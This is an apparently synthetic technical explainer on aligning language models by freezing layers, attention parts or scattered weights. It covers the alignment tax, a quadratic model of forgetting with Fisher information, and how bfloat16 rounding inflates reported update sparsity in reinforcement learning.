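# Aligning language models by training only some of their layers or weights

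## Alignment training, its cost, and what it means to freeze weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a huge body of unlabelled text. They then give it alignment training, so that it follows instructions, gives answers that people prefer and refuses some requests. The model can lose some of its earlier knowledge and skill in this second stage. One proposed remedy is to freeze most of the model, so that alignment training changes only a few layers, only the attention parts, or a small, scattered set of individual weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This approach is attractive if alignment requires changing only a small part of the model, and if freezing the rest preserves its abilities. Both are open questions. Most of the evidence comes from freely downloadable models of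 1 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest systems in use.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design but have separate weights. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. For example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

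A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and a normalization step rescales the vector before each part. Attention moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes for the Llama family.

Attention in Llama 3 8B has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices turn the incoming vector at each position into three new vectors. Attention compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to get a set of proportions, then averages the values in those proportions. The output matrix maps the result back to length 4,096. The model does this in 32 parallel attention heads, each with its own slice of the query and output matrices. Every four heads share one slice of the key matrix and one of the value matrix, so these two matrices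 are each a quarter of the size of the query matrix.

The feed-forward part has three matrices: gate, up and down. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual formula for Llama-style models:

FFN(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

Here x is the incoming vector, SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate and up matrices widen the vector to 14,336 numbers, each counted as one neuron, and the down matrix narrows it again.

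*LILA* (2026) counts 41.94 million attention weights and 176.16 million feed-forward weights in each layer of this model, or about 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion over its 32 layers. Another billion or so weights are outside the layers, in one table that turns tokens into vectors and another that turns vectors back into token scores. (The table sizes are calculated from the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layer dimensions.) Attention is therefore about 17% of the whole model, the feed-forward parts 70% and the two tables 13%. Normalization adds a negligible number of weights. In the older Llama 2 7B, attention has 32% of the weights and the feed-forward parts 64%, so training only attention trains nearly twice as large a share of that model.

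### How alignment training works

In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe pre-training as optimizing a model without a particular later task in mind, and fine-tuning as then adapting the same weights to a purpose. Fine-tuning for alignment usually takes three forms, often applied in sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Training lowers a loss, which is the sum of −log π(token) over the tokens of the example answer, where π(token) is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) stress that SFT is off-policy because the training text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

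Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give the loss for one pair as

−log σ(β m), where m = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this step, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. At first the two models are identical and m is zero. Training then increases m, which only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so both answers can become less likely overall.

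Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It is on-policy because the model trains on its own current output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on human comparisons of answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a lighter variant that drops one of PPO's auxiliary networks. Rejection sampling is a simpler relative that samples several answers per prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeats. It is the main method used in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

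### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general knowledge or skill a model loses through alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score after. Forgetting is a broader term for a drop in earlier abilities after any kind of training.

In an example from August 2026, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 42,500 pairs of answers that human judges had compared for harmlessness, allowing every weight to change. The model's agreement with the judges on new pairs rose from 45.25% to 53.92%, but its average over five general tests fell from 76.86 to 71.44. Grade-school mathematics fell most (84.91 to 76.57) and general knowledge fell least (68.78 to 65.66). The same training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba, raised agreement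 by a similar 8.06 points but lowered the general average by only 1.49. The results evidently depend heavily on the starting model. The alignment score is also narrow, because it measures only which of two ready-made answers the model assigns a higher probability, not what the model would write itself.

### Freezing as a choice of mask

One line of notation covers nearly every way of freezing part of a model:

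new weights = old weights + M ⊙ Δ

Δ is the change that training makes to the weights. The mask M has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the weight may change and 0 if it stays frozen. In practice, as in *GEM* (2025), the program multiplies each training step by M, entry by entry, before applying it. This gives a different Δ from training every weight and then masking the total change, because the free weights adjust to the others staying fixed.

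Freezing layers, training only attention and training scattered weights differ only in which entries of the mask are ones. The numbers for Llama 3 8B are as follows.

| What may change | Where M is 1 | Free weights | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | everywhere | 8.03 billion | 100% |
| The last 8 layers | all matrices of 8 layers | 1.74 billion | 22% |
| Attention only | 4 of the 7 matrices in every layer | 1.34 billion | 17% |
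| A scattered 5% | single entries throughout | 0.40 billion | 5% |

Using a mask requires choosing which weights to train. A common procedure computes an importance score for each weight, neuron, head or layer and trains those with the highest scores. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, instead freezes the highest-scoring weights and trains the others, reasoning that changing the frozen ones would disturb the model most. A mask controls only which weights change. It doesn't limit how far the trained weights move or stop their changes from altering the inputs to the frozen ones.

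Some methods fix the mask before training, as *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) does. Others change it during training. *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts* (2025) updates the mask during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and then holds it constant. Unless a method that changes the mask resets the weights it drops, the finished model differs from its starting point at every position that was free at any time, which can be many more positions than the mask had at once. If the mask is fixed, the ranking used to choose it can go out of date. When Aguilar recomputed a gradient-based score during fine-tuning of two small Qwen models, the new set of weights had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.47 to 0.55 with the previous one after 40 epochs. (Jaccard overlap is the number of weights in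 both sets divided by the number in either.) A second score, based on the activity flowing into each weight, was more stable, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.76.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, often appears in the same comparisons but restricts something else. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B, whose product it adds to W. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, write this as

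W_new = W + (α/r) A B

where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the width of A and the height of B. With r = 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix. Yet their product generally alters all 16.8 million entries. What LoRA limits is rank: the change can act along at most 16 independent directions. A random mask with 131,072 ones does the opposite, leaving more than 99% of the entries untouched while allowing a change of full rank. LoRA has a location only in the sense that someone chooses which matrices receive it. Its inventors adapted only the query and value matrices, and standard practice has since moved to all seven. On Llama 3 8B that means about 42 million trained numbers, half a percent of the model's size, whose products can alter 87% of its weights.

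### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Claims that alignment "lives in" some part of a model can rest on answers to quite different questions:

1. Where do the weights change when all of them are free?
2. Which parts cause the aligned behaviour in the finished model?
3. Which parts are enough to train, if the rest stay frozen?

To find where weights change, researchers subtract the old weights from the new. To find which parts of a model cause a behaviour, they intervene on it, typically with activation patching, in which they copy internal activations from one model or run into another and check whether the behaviour transfers. To find whether training one part is enough, they have to train only that part and test the result. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because a large weight change may have no effect on the behaviour, and a part that causes the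 behaviour may be a poor one to train.

The clearest evidence of a gap between where a model seems to store something and where it is best edited concerns facts rather than alignment. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they used a form of activation patching to trace which layers' activations restored the right answer after noise had corrupted the prompt. They then overwrote the fact by editing one layer at a time. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of where tracing located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

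Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found something similar for SFT. In Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the weight matrices that mattered for a task shifted during ordinary training, more in attention than in the feed-forward parts, even on a task where the starting model already scored above 85%. They then trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, chosen by a causal analysis of the starting model. On an arithmetic task this beat training everything, but it did no better than training 800 components drawn at random in the same proportion of attention to feed-forward. The benefit there therefore came from training fewer components, not from how they were chosen. Components located after a full training run did give an advantage, which suggests that the first analysis was done at the wrong time. However, when the task was to remove biological knowledge, even the components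 located in the starting model did slightly better than random ones.

Finer masks are also harder to validate. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses patching to narrow its search from layers to single weight matrices, then picks individual weights within those matrices by a gradient-based score. It states that its causal claim covers the matrices but not the individual weights. Nobody has an independent record of which weights in an ordinary model encode what, and *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing one localization method with another measures only whether they agree.

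### Comparing capability at equal alignment

A freezing method may preserve general ability only because it trains the model less. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that models which change less will forget less, and the common quadratic approximation, in which the damage to old abilities grows with the square of the update, predicts the same. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, were zero, the model would forget nothing but also learn nothing. Measurements of retained capability therefore mean little without measurements of the alignment achieved.

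Kim and colleagues trained all weights on either the full preference data or a random 5% of it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 5% of the data halved the loss of general capability, from 1.49 points to 0.70. That figure is misleading on its own, because the gain in harmlessness also more than halved, from 8.06 to 3.46. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the loss fell from 5.42 to 1.08, while the gain fell only from 8.67 to 7.00. Any freezing method for that Llama model has to beat training all weights on 5% of the data, as well as the full run.

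Other comparisons show the same trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that several methods that kept old abilities ended with much lower accuracy on the new task. Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, LoRA, penalties on weight change and several other remedies on a 3-billion-parameter model, and found that they reduced both the alignment tax and the reward. They then varied the strength of each remedy and plotted reward against retained ability, to compare how much each method retained at the same reward. Among the basic remedies, plain averaging of the weights from before and after RLHF, which freezes none of them, was nearly always the best.

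Restricting weight updates can still do more than slow training down. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fit the new task equally well, although at high learning rates it could forget more. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and forgot less, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics.

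The learning rate of the unrestricted run matters at least as much. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish until all reached the same loss, and those with lower learning rates in the second stage forgot less. Joshi and colleagues saw the same effect in a larger model. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, two settings differed by only 1.03 points on the new task but by 9.27 points on old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) had reported that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning at similar gains, and that lowering the learning rate sacrifices the gain. Joshi and colleagues repeated its worst case of SFT forgetting and found a setting that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Their tasks were new skills rather than alignment, and they leave DPO to later work. But a study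 that compares freezing with full training at a single high learning rate may attribute to freezing a benefit that a lower learning rate would also have produced. A fair comparison would use full training with a well-chosen learning rate, at the same level of alignment.

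## Why freezing weights can limit forgetting, and when it cannot

The usual argument for freezing starts from what a small update does to old skills. Let L_old be the model's loss on text that exercises those skills, and let d_i be the change that alignment training makes to weight i. Near the starting model, a Taylor expansion gives

change in L_old ≈ Σ_i g_i d_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij d_i d_j

Here g_i is the slope of the old loss along weight i. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives: H_ii measures how sharply the loss curves along weight i, and the other entries measure how pairs of weights interact. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, keep only the second sum, assuming that the slopes are close to zero and the update is small. The usual reason for ignoring the slopes, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026)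 explains, is that long pre-training has already made them small. Dropping the interactions as well, and writing h_i for H_ii, leaves

damage ≈ ½ Σ h_i d_i²

The number h_i is the sensitivity of the old skills to weight i. Changing a weight with zero sensitivity causes no forgetting, and doubling an update quadruples the forgetting it causes. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) explains forgetting by the same two factors, the curvature of the old loss and the size of the update. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies them to safety training.

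### A worked example with two weights

A mask sets some of the d_i to zero. Whether this reduces forgetting depends on how far the other weights must then move to produce the same alignment. Suppose the effects of small changes add, so that the alignment gained is Σ a_i d_i, where a_i is the gain per unit change in weight i. Suppose also that training stops when this sum reaches 1, so that no method forgets less just because it aligns the model less.

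If we train only weight i, it must move by 1/a_i, and the damage to old skills is h_i / (2a_i²). The best weights to train are therefore those with a high ratio a_i²/h_i, which affect alignment a lot and old skills little.

In this example, two weights have sensitivities h = (10, 1), so old skills depend mostly on weight 1. The table gives the damage when both weights are equally useful for alignment and when weight 2 is only a fifth as useful as weight 1. A plain gradient step moves each weight in proportion to its a_i.

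| Update | Damage if a = (1, 1) | Damage if a = (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step on both weights | 1.375 | 4.64 |
| Weight 2 alone | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Weight 1 alone | 5 | 5 |
| Best possible update | 0.4545 | 3.57 |

In the first case, freezing the sensitive weight cuts the damage from 1.375 to 0.5, close to the minimum. In the second case, the same mask nearly triples the damage, because weight 2 has to move by 5 units to make the alignment change, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Freezing the weights that old skills depend on can therefore increase the damage when alignment requires changing those same weights.

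The best possible update does damage equal to 1 / (2 Σ a_i²/h_i), where the sum runs over the free weights. Freeing another weight can only increase the sum, so the best masked update never does less damage than the best unrestricted one. A mask helps only because ordinary training follows the alignment gradient and ignores h_i. With billions of weights, freezing one more lowers the damage of a plain gradient step only if its sensitivity h_i is more than about twice the average, where the average counts each weight in proportion to a_i².

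A random mask makes no such selection. If it frees a share p of the weights, they are a fair sample of all the weights, but each must move 1/p times as far to reach the same alignment. The damage is then p × (1/p)² = 1/p times that of training everything, which is double for a random half and twenty times for a random 5%. In practice, a masked run may instead stop at a lower level of alignment. Training a random half with unchanged step sizes gives half the alignment and half the damage, while halving the step on every weight gives the same alignment with a quarter of the damage. In this model, lowering the learning rate is therefore always better than using a random mask.

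Published selection rules often use only one side of the ratio. *Model-Dowser* (2026) freezes the weights to which a multimodal model's outputs are most sensitive, much as Aguilar does in language models. This rule uses only h_i. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use only a_i. They put LoRA only in layers that are sensitive to the new task, which they identify with a proxy that takes little compute. After mathematics training, their Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.9 on mathematics and 58.1 on commonsense questions, compared with 65.8 and 43.8 for LoRA in every layer. The starting model scored 59.1 on the commonsense questions. Using a_i alone can evidently work, at least for a new skill such as mathematics. But when Pang and colleagues trained each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately, some layers reduced general ability more than others, and their selection rule does not use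 that difference.

*On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) ranks weights by a ratio that looks the same, the squared gradient divided by h_i, but here h_i is the curvature of the new task's loss. The ranking therefore finds the weights that can reduce the new loss most, and it contains no information about old skills. In practice, the paper replaces h_i with the same constant for every weight, so the ranking depends only on the squared gradient.

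### Estimating sensitivity with Fisher information

The full Hessian of Llama 3 8B would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The usual substitute for h_i is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = average over examples of [∂ log π(y | x) / ∂w_i]²

Here x is a prompt, y an answer and w_i the weight. To estimate how sensitive old skills are to each weight, researchers compute the gradient for each example of those skills, square every entry and average the squares across examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, chose this quantity because it matches the second derivative near a minimum of the loss, needs only first derivatives and is never negative.

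Pang and colleagues show that Fisher information also measures how much an update changes the model's outputs. For a small update d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's output distributions before and after the update is about ½ dᵀF d, where F is the full Fisher matrix. Strictly, this holds when y is sampled from the model itself. Most studies instead use the answers in a dataset, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. This can differ from F where the model fits those answers poorly.

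Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the score in a penalty rather than a mask. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds (λ/2) Σ F_i d_i² to the new loss, where F_i is a weight's Fisher information and d_i is its change from its old value. This pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a strength that depends on the weight's importance. A mask is the extreme version, with an infinite penalty on changes to the frozen weights and none on changes to the others. When a small network learned several versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, an equal penalty on all weights protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. Weighting the penalty by Fisher information allowed it to learn both.

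There is some evidence that the weighting matters in language models too. *MixSD* (2026) compared two predictors of forgetting in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, using about 40 training checkpoints of each. The size of the update correlated only weakly with forgetting (0.34, 0.02 and 0.10). How strongly the update pointed along Fisher-sensitive weights correlated much better (0.56, 0.82 and 0.57). However, these models were learning new knowledge rather than alignment. The Fisher scores also came from the same five benchmarks that measured forgetting, so the result applies when you know in advance which skills to protect.

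### Where the local model breaks down

The diagonal score ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have sensitivity 1 and an interaction term H_12 of 0.9. The diagonal formula gives a damage of 1 for moving both by one unit, whatever the directions. The true quadratic damage is 1.9 if they move the same way and only 0.1 if they move in opposite ways, because the second change largely cancels the first. Freezing one weight prevents this cancellation. Interactions can also reduce the penalty for a random mask, but for a plain gradient step they can't, on average, turn that penalty into a benefit.

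Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their importance score by adding noise to the weights of a network trained to play the video game Breakout. As expected, noise that was smaller on important weights did less harm than equal noise on all weights. Noise restricted to weights that the score rated as irrelevant should have done no harm, but it did as much as the noise that was smaller on important weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights don't matter. This error is serious for a mask, because nothing restrains the weights it frees.

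Estimates based on the score can be far off in language models too. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used diagonal Fisher information to estimate how much new knowledge could be written into a model, and the estimates were off by a factor of up to 383.

The assumption of a small update is harder to repair. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, built a local model of how small weight changes affect a language model's confidence in individual facts. In tests on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, its predictions for small changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the local model. Their model is first-order, but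 the quadratic model has the same problem, because accuracy near the starting weights doesn't guarantee accuracy where forgetting happens.

Alignment runs also depart from the quadratic model. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, commonsense scores rose early in RLHF before they fell. If the slopes g_i were zero and the starting model were at a minimum, no update could improve an old skill. Kim and colleagues trained on either all of their preference data or 5% of it, and their results don't follow the square law either. For Llama, the smaller run achieved 81% of the alignment gain, so the square law predicts 65% of the damage, but the damage was only 20%. For Qwen, it achieved 43% of the gain, which predicts 18% of the damage, but the damage was 47%. Test scores measure the loss imperfectly, and using less data may change the direction of the update. Still, errors in both directions suggest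 that the quadratic model is better for ranking masks than for predicting how many points a benchmark will lose.

### The argument that a mask is a regularizer

*HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different justification for freezing. It proposes Half Fine-Tuning, which trains a random half of the weights and freezes the rest. Its argument, taken from Fu and colleagues, treats a mask as a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that discourages some solutions.

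Let θ be the weights, θ₀ their starting values, M the mask written as a diagonal matrix, and L the loss on the new training data. Masked training solves a constrained problem:

minimize L(θ) subject to ‖(I − M)(θ − θ₀)‖² = 0

The constraint says that the frozen weights don't move. Writing R(θ) for the squared length on its left, the Lagrangian form of the same problem is

min over θ, max over λ, of L(θ) + λR(θ)

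If any frozen weight moves, R is positive and the inner maximum is infinite, so the solution has to keep those weights fixed. Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum can only lower the value or leave it unchanged, and so can replacing the maximum over λ by the single choice λ = 1. Therefore

min max [L + λR] ≥ max min [L + λR] ≥ min [L + R]

Hui and colleagues conclude that Half Fine-Tuning optimizes an upper bound on a regularized version of full fine-tuning, and that this helps explain why it works.

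The inequality is correct, and it has a shorter proof. The masked solution has R = 0, so its value in the regularized problem is L, and the minimum of that problem can't be higher. A model with frozen weights therefore fits the new data no better than a model that is only penalized for moving them. The inequality covers only the new training loss and the distance that the frozen weights move, not the loss on old tasks.

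In the two-weight example, let the new loss be (Σ a_i d_i − 1)², which is zero once alignment is complete. Training either weight alone can bring the loss to zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 ≥ 0 for both masks. Yet with a = (1, 1), one mask does ten times as much damage to old skills as the other. Because the inequality holds equally for every mask, we can't use it to show that a particular mask preserves anything.

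Fu and colleagues then prove that training fewer weights gives a tighter bound on how much the loss on a training example changes when that example is left out. This also tightens the bound on the gap between training error and error on new examples of the same task. The proof averages R over random masks, which turns it into a penalty on the movement of all weights. That penalty is part of the regularized problem, but actual masked training does not restrain the weights it trains. The experiments also measure performance only on the new tasks. With RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, training a random 0.5% of the weights scored 74.55 on average, training all of them scored 74.78, and training the 0.5% with the largest gradients scored 77.12.

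The regularizer argument applies to forgetting only if we also assume that staying close to the old weights preserves old skills. If all weights are equally sensitive, this assumption gives the quadratic model with every h_i the same. In that model, freezing any useful weight increases the damage at equal alignment, because the other weights must move further to compensate. The case for a mask therefore depends on differences in sensitivity, which the regularizer argument leaves out.

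### Predictions for the experiments

The local model is rough, but it makes predictions that experiments with real masks can check:

1. At equal alignment, a random mask should preserve no more than training every weight. Hui and colleagues report better retention from a random half, so either alignment was not equal in the relevant sense or the benefit comes from something outside the local model.
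2. A mask chosen by a_i²/h_i should beat a random mask of the same size, and a mask that frees the lowest-ranked weights should do worse than random.
3. Freezing the weights most important to old skills should work when alignment can use other weights, and backfire when the two overlap. A single rule may therefore succeed for one kind of alignment training and fail for another on the same model.
4. Shrinking a well-chosen mask should reduce forgetting only up to a point. Beyond it, the few remaining weights have to move so far that they do more damage, or the model no longer reaches the same alignment.

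## Which weights reinforcement learning changes when nothing is frozen

One way to choose a mask is to train every weight once, see which ones change, and train only those next time. If training changed only a small share of the weights anyway, freezing the rest would make little difference. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO do change only a small share. Later studies traced much of this pattern to rounding in the number format that stores the weights. The remaining claim is narrower and gives weaker support for freezing than the original result seemed to.

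### How many stored weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models with the models they started from. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same before and after training:

update sparsity = 1 − (weights that differ) / (all weights)

A weight counts as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.00001. Unchanged weights keep their old values instead of becoming zero, so a sparse update doesn't produce a sparse model.

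Across ten models and seven training algorithms, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The table shows seven of the models, with a second count at a much stricter tolerance.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
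| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

KTO and ORPO are related to DPO, but KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO needs no reference model. PRIME is a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards individual steps of reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the largest model in the comparison, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, but SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in three models from the same families.

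The percentages depend on the tolerance. With the stricter one, the KTO model's figure falls from 96.0% to 71.8% and the PPO model's from 80.8% to 52.5%. Another ORPO model, reported only in the appendix, kept 53.2% at the looser tolerance, so 68.5% is not a lower limit.

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix received a similarly sparse update. Only the normalization weights hardly changed at all. The updates also had nearly full rank: in four models, the average was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. They were therefore unlike LoRA updates, which have low rank. None of this gives a reason to free particular layers, or attention alone, in this kind of training. (SFT has a depth profile of its own, which the next section covers.)

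Mukherjee and colleagues think updates are sparse when the training text resembles what the model would write itself. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, although this was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 7.7% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr 7B. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with it, 68.8% without). However, some of these models are public checkpoints with their own training settings, so the comparisons don't hold the learning rate constant, which turned out to be a serious gap.

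### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained all of a model's weights, then built a mask that was 1 wherever a weight had changed. They then retrained the starting model with this mask, using the same data, settings and number of steps. They did this for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and for PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The masked runs scored slightly higher than the full runs. With DPO, the average over five reasoning and knowledge tests was 41.9 for the masked run and 40.3 for the full run. With PRIME, the scores on 500 competition mathematics problems were 72.2 and 69.8. The masked and full runs matched on 94.0% of the weights after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched.

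Researchers can't yet use this as a freezing method, because they learn the mask only by completing the full run they wanted to avoid. It also can't reduce the alignment tax, because a model nearly identical to the fully trained one has forgotten nearly as much. If the two models really are almost the same, the higher scores, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, are probably noise rather than a benefit of freezing.

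Much of the match is also automatic. A weight outside the mask keeps its starting value in the masked run and, by definition, also ended the full run at that value, within the tolerance. If the full PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, like the released PRIME model, then 77 of the 90.5 percentage points were guaranteed, and only about 59% of the remaining weights matched. The looser tolerance is also very loose, because at the learning rate used here, 0.0000005, a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by 0.0001.

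A mask from one run could still be useful for another. Mukherjee and colleagues trained with DPO twice, changing only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, a DPO run changed 33.2% of the weights that a PRIME run had changed, compared with 12.9% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reusing part of the mask from a method that needs less compute, such as DPO, in one that needs more. For these DPO and PRIME runs, the reused mask would be much better than a random one but would miss about two thirds of the weights that PRIME changes.

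### How bfloat16 hides small steps

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the spacing is (1/64)/128, or about 0.000122. Each weight is rounded to the nearest available value, so the stored weight changes only if the true value moves more than halfway to the next one, about 0.000061.

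Training steps are usually far smaller than this. Adam, the standard optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so each step usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. With a learning rate of one millionth, which is common in reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, or about six if the learning rate is ten times higher.

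Whether the hidden steps accumulate or are lost depends on how the software stores the weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the optimizer keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, and rounds it to bfloat16 to generate text. Near 0.02, float32 values are only about two billionths apart, so small steps accumulate in the master copy until the rounded copy changes. If the software stores the weights only in bfloat16 and rounds to the nearest value, each small step rounds back to the old value, so the steps never add up.

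The threshold is roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, so large weights need larger steps than small ones to register a change. The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 distorts the count in the other direction, because neighbouring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than the tolerance, so a weight that small can change and still count as unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected this with a relative test. It counts two weights as the same only if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one, which in bfloat16 happens only when the stored numbers are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The gap between the methods is still wide, but reinforcement learning's updates no longer look sparse in every case. The lowest reinforcement learning figures came from a model with 1.5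 billion weights and a long training run.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two of the same models using the older fixed tolerance. By that tolerance, training left 77.4% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, compared with 53.8% by the corrected measure. For DeepCoder-1.5B, a programming model, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. The choice of tolerance alone accounts for these differences of about 24 percentage points.

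Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, so that more steps would be large enough not to be rounded away. They report that the apparent sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead repeated their reinforcement learning in a different number format, float32. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

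### Counts in full precision

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gap between the two copies directly in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. At their learning rate of three millionths, a typical step is too small to immediately change the bfloat16 value of any weight larger than about 0.0008, and 97.6% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than that.

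Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the float32 and bfloat16 copies of the weights in a model with 30 billion weights, under five reinforcement learning set-ups. Each update changed 99.4% to 99.7% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 ones. In the GRPO run, the share that changed was 2.4% in float16, which has ten bits for the digits, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The same training therefore looks more or less sparse depending on the format used for the comparison. These figures are for single updates, so they aren't directly comparable with the totals for whole training runs above.

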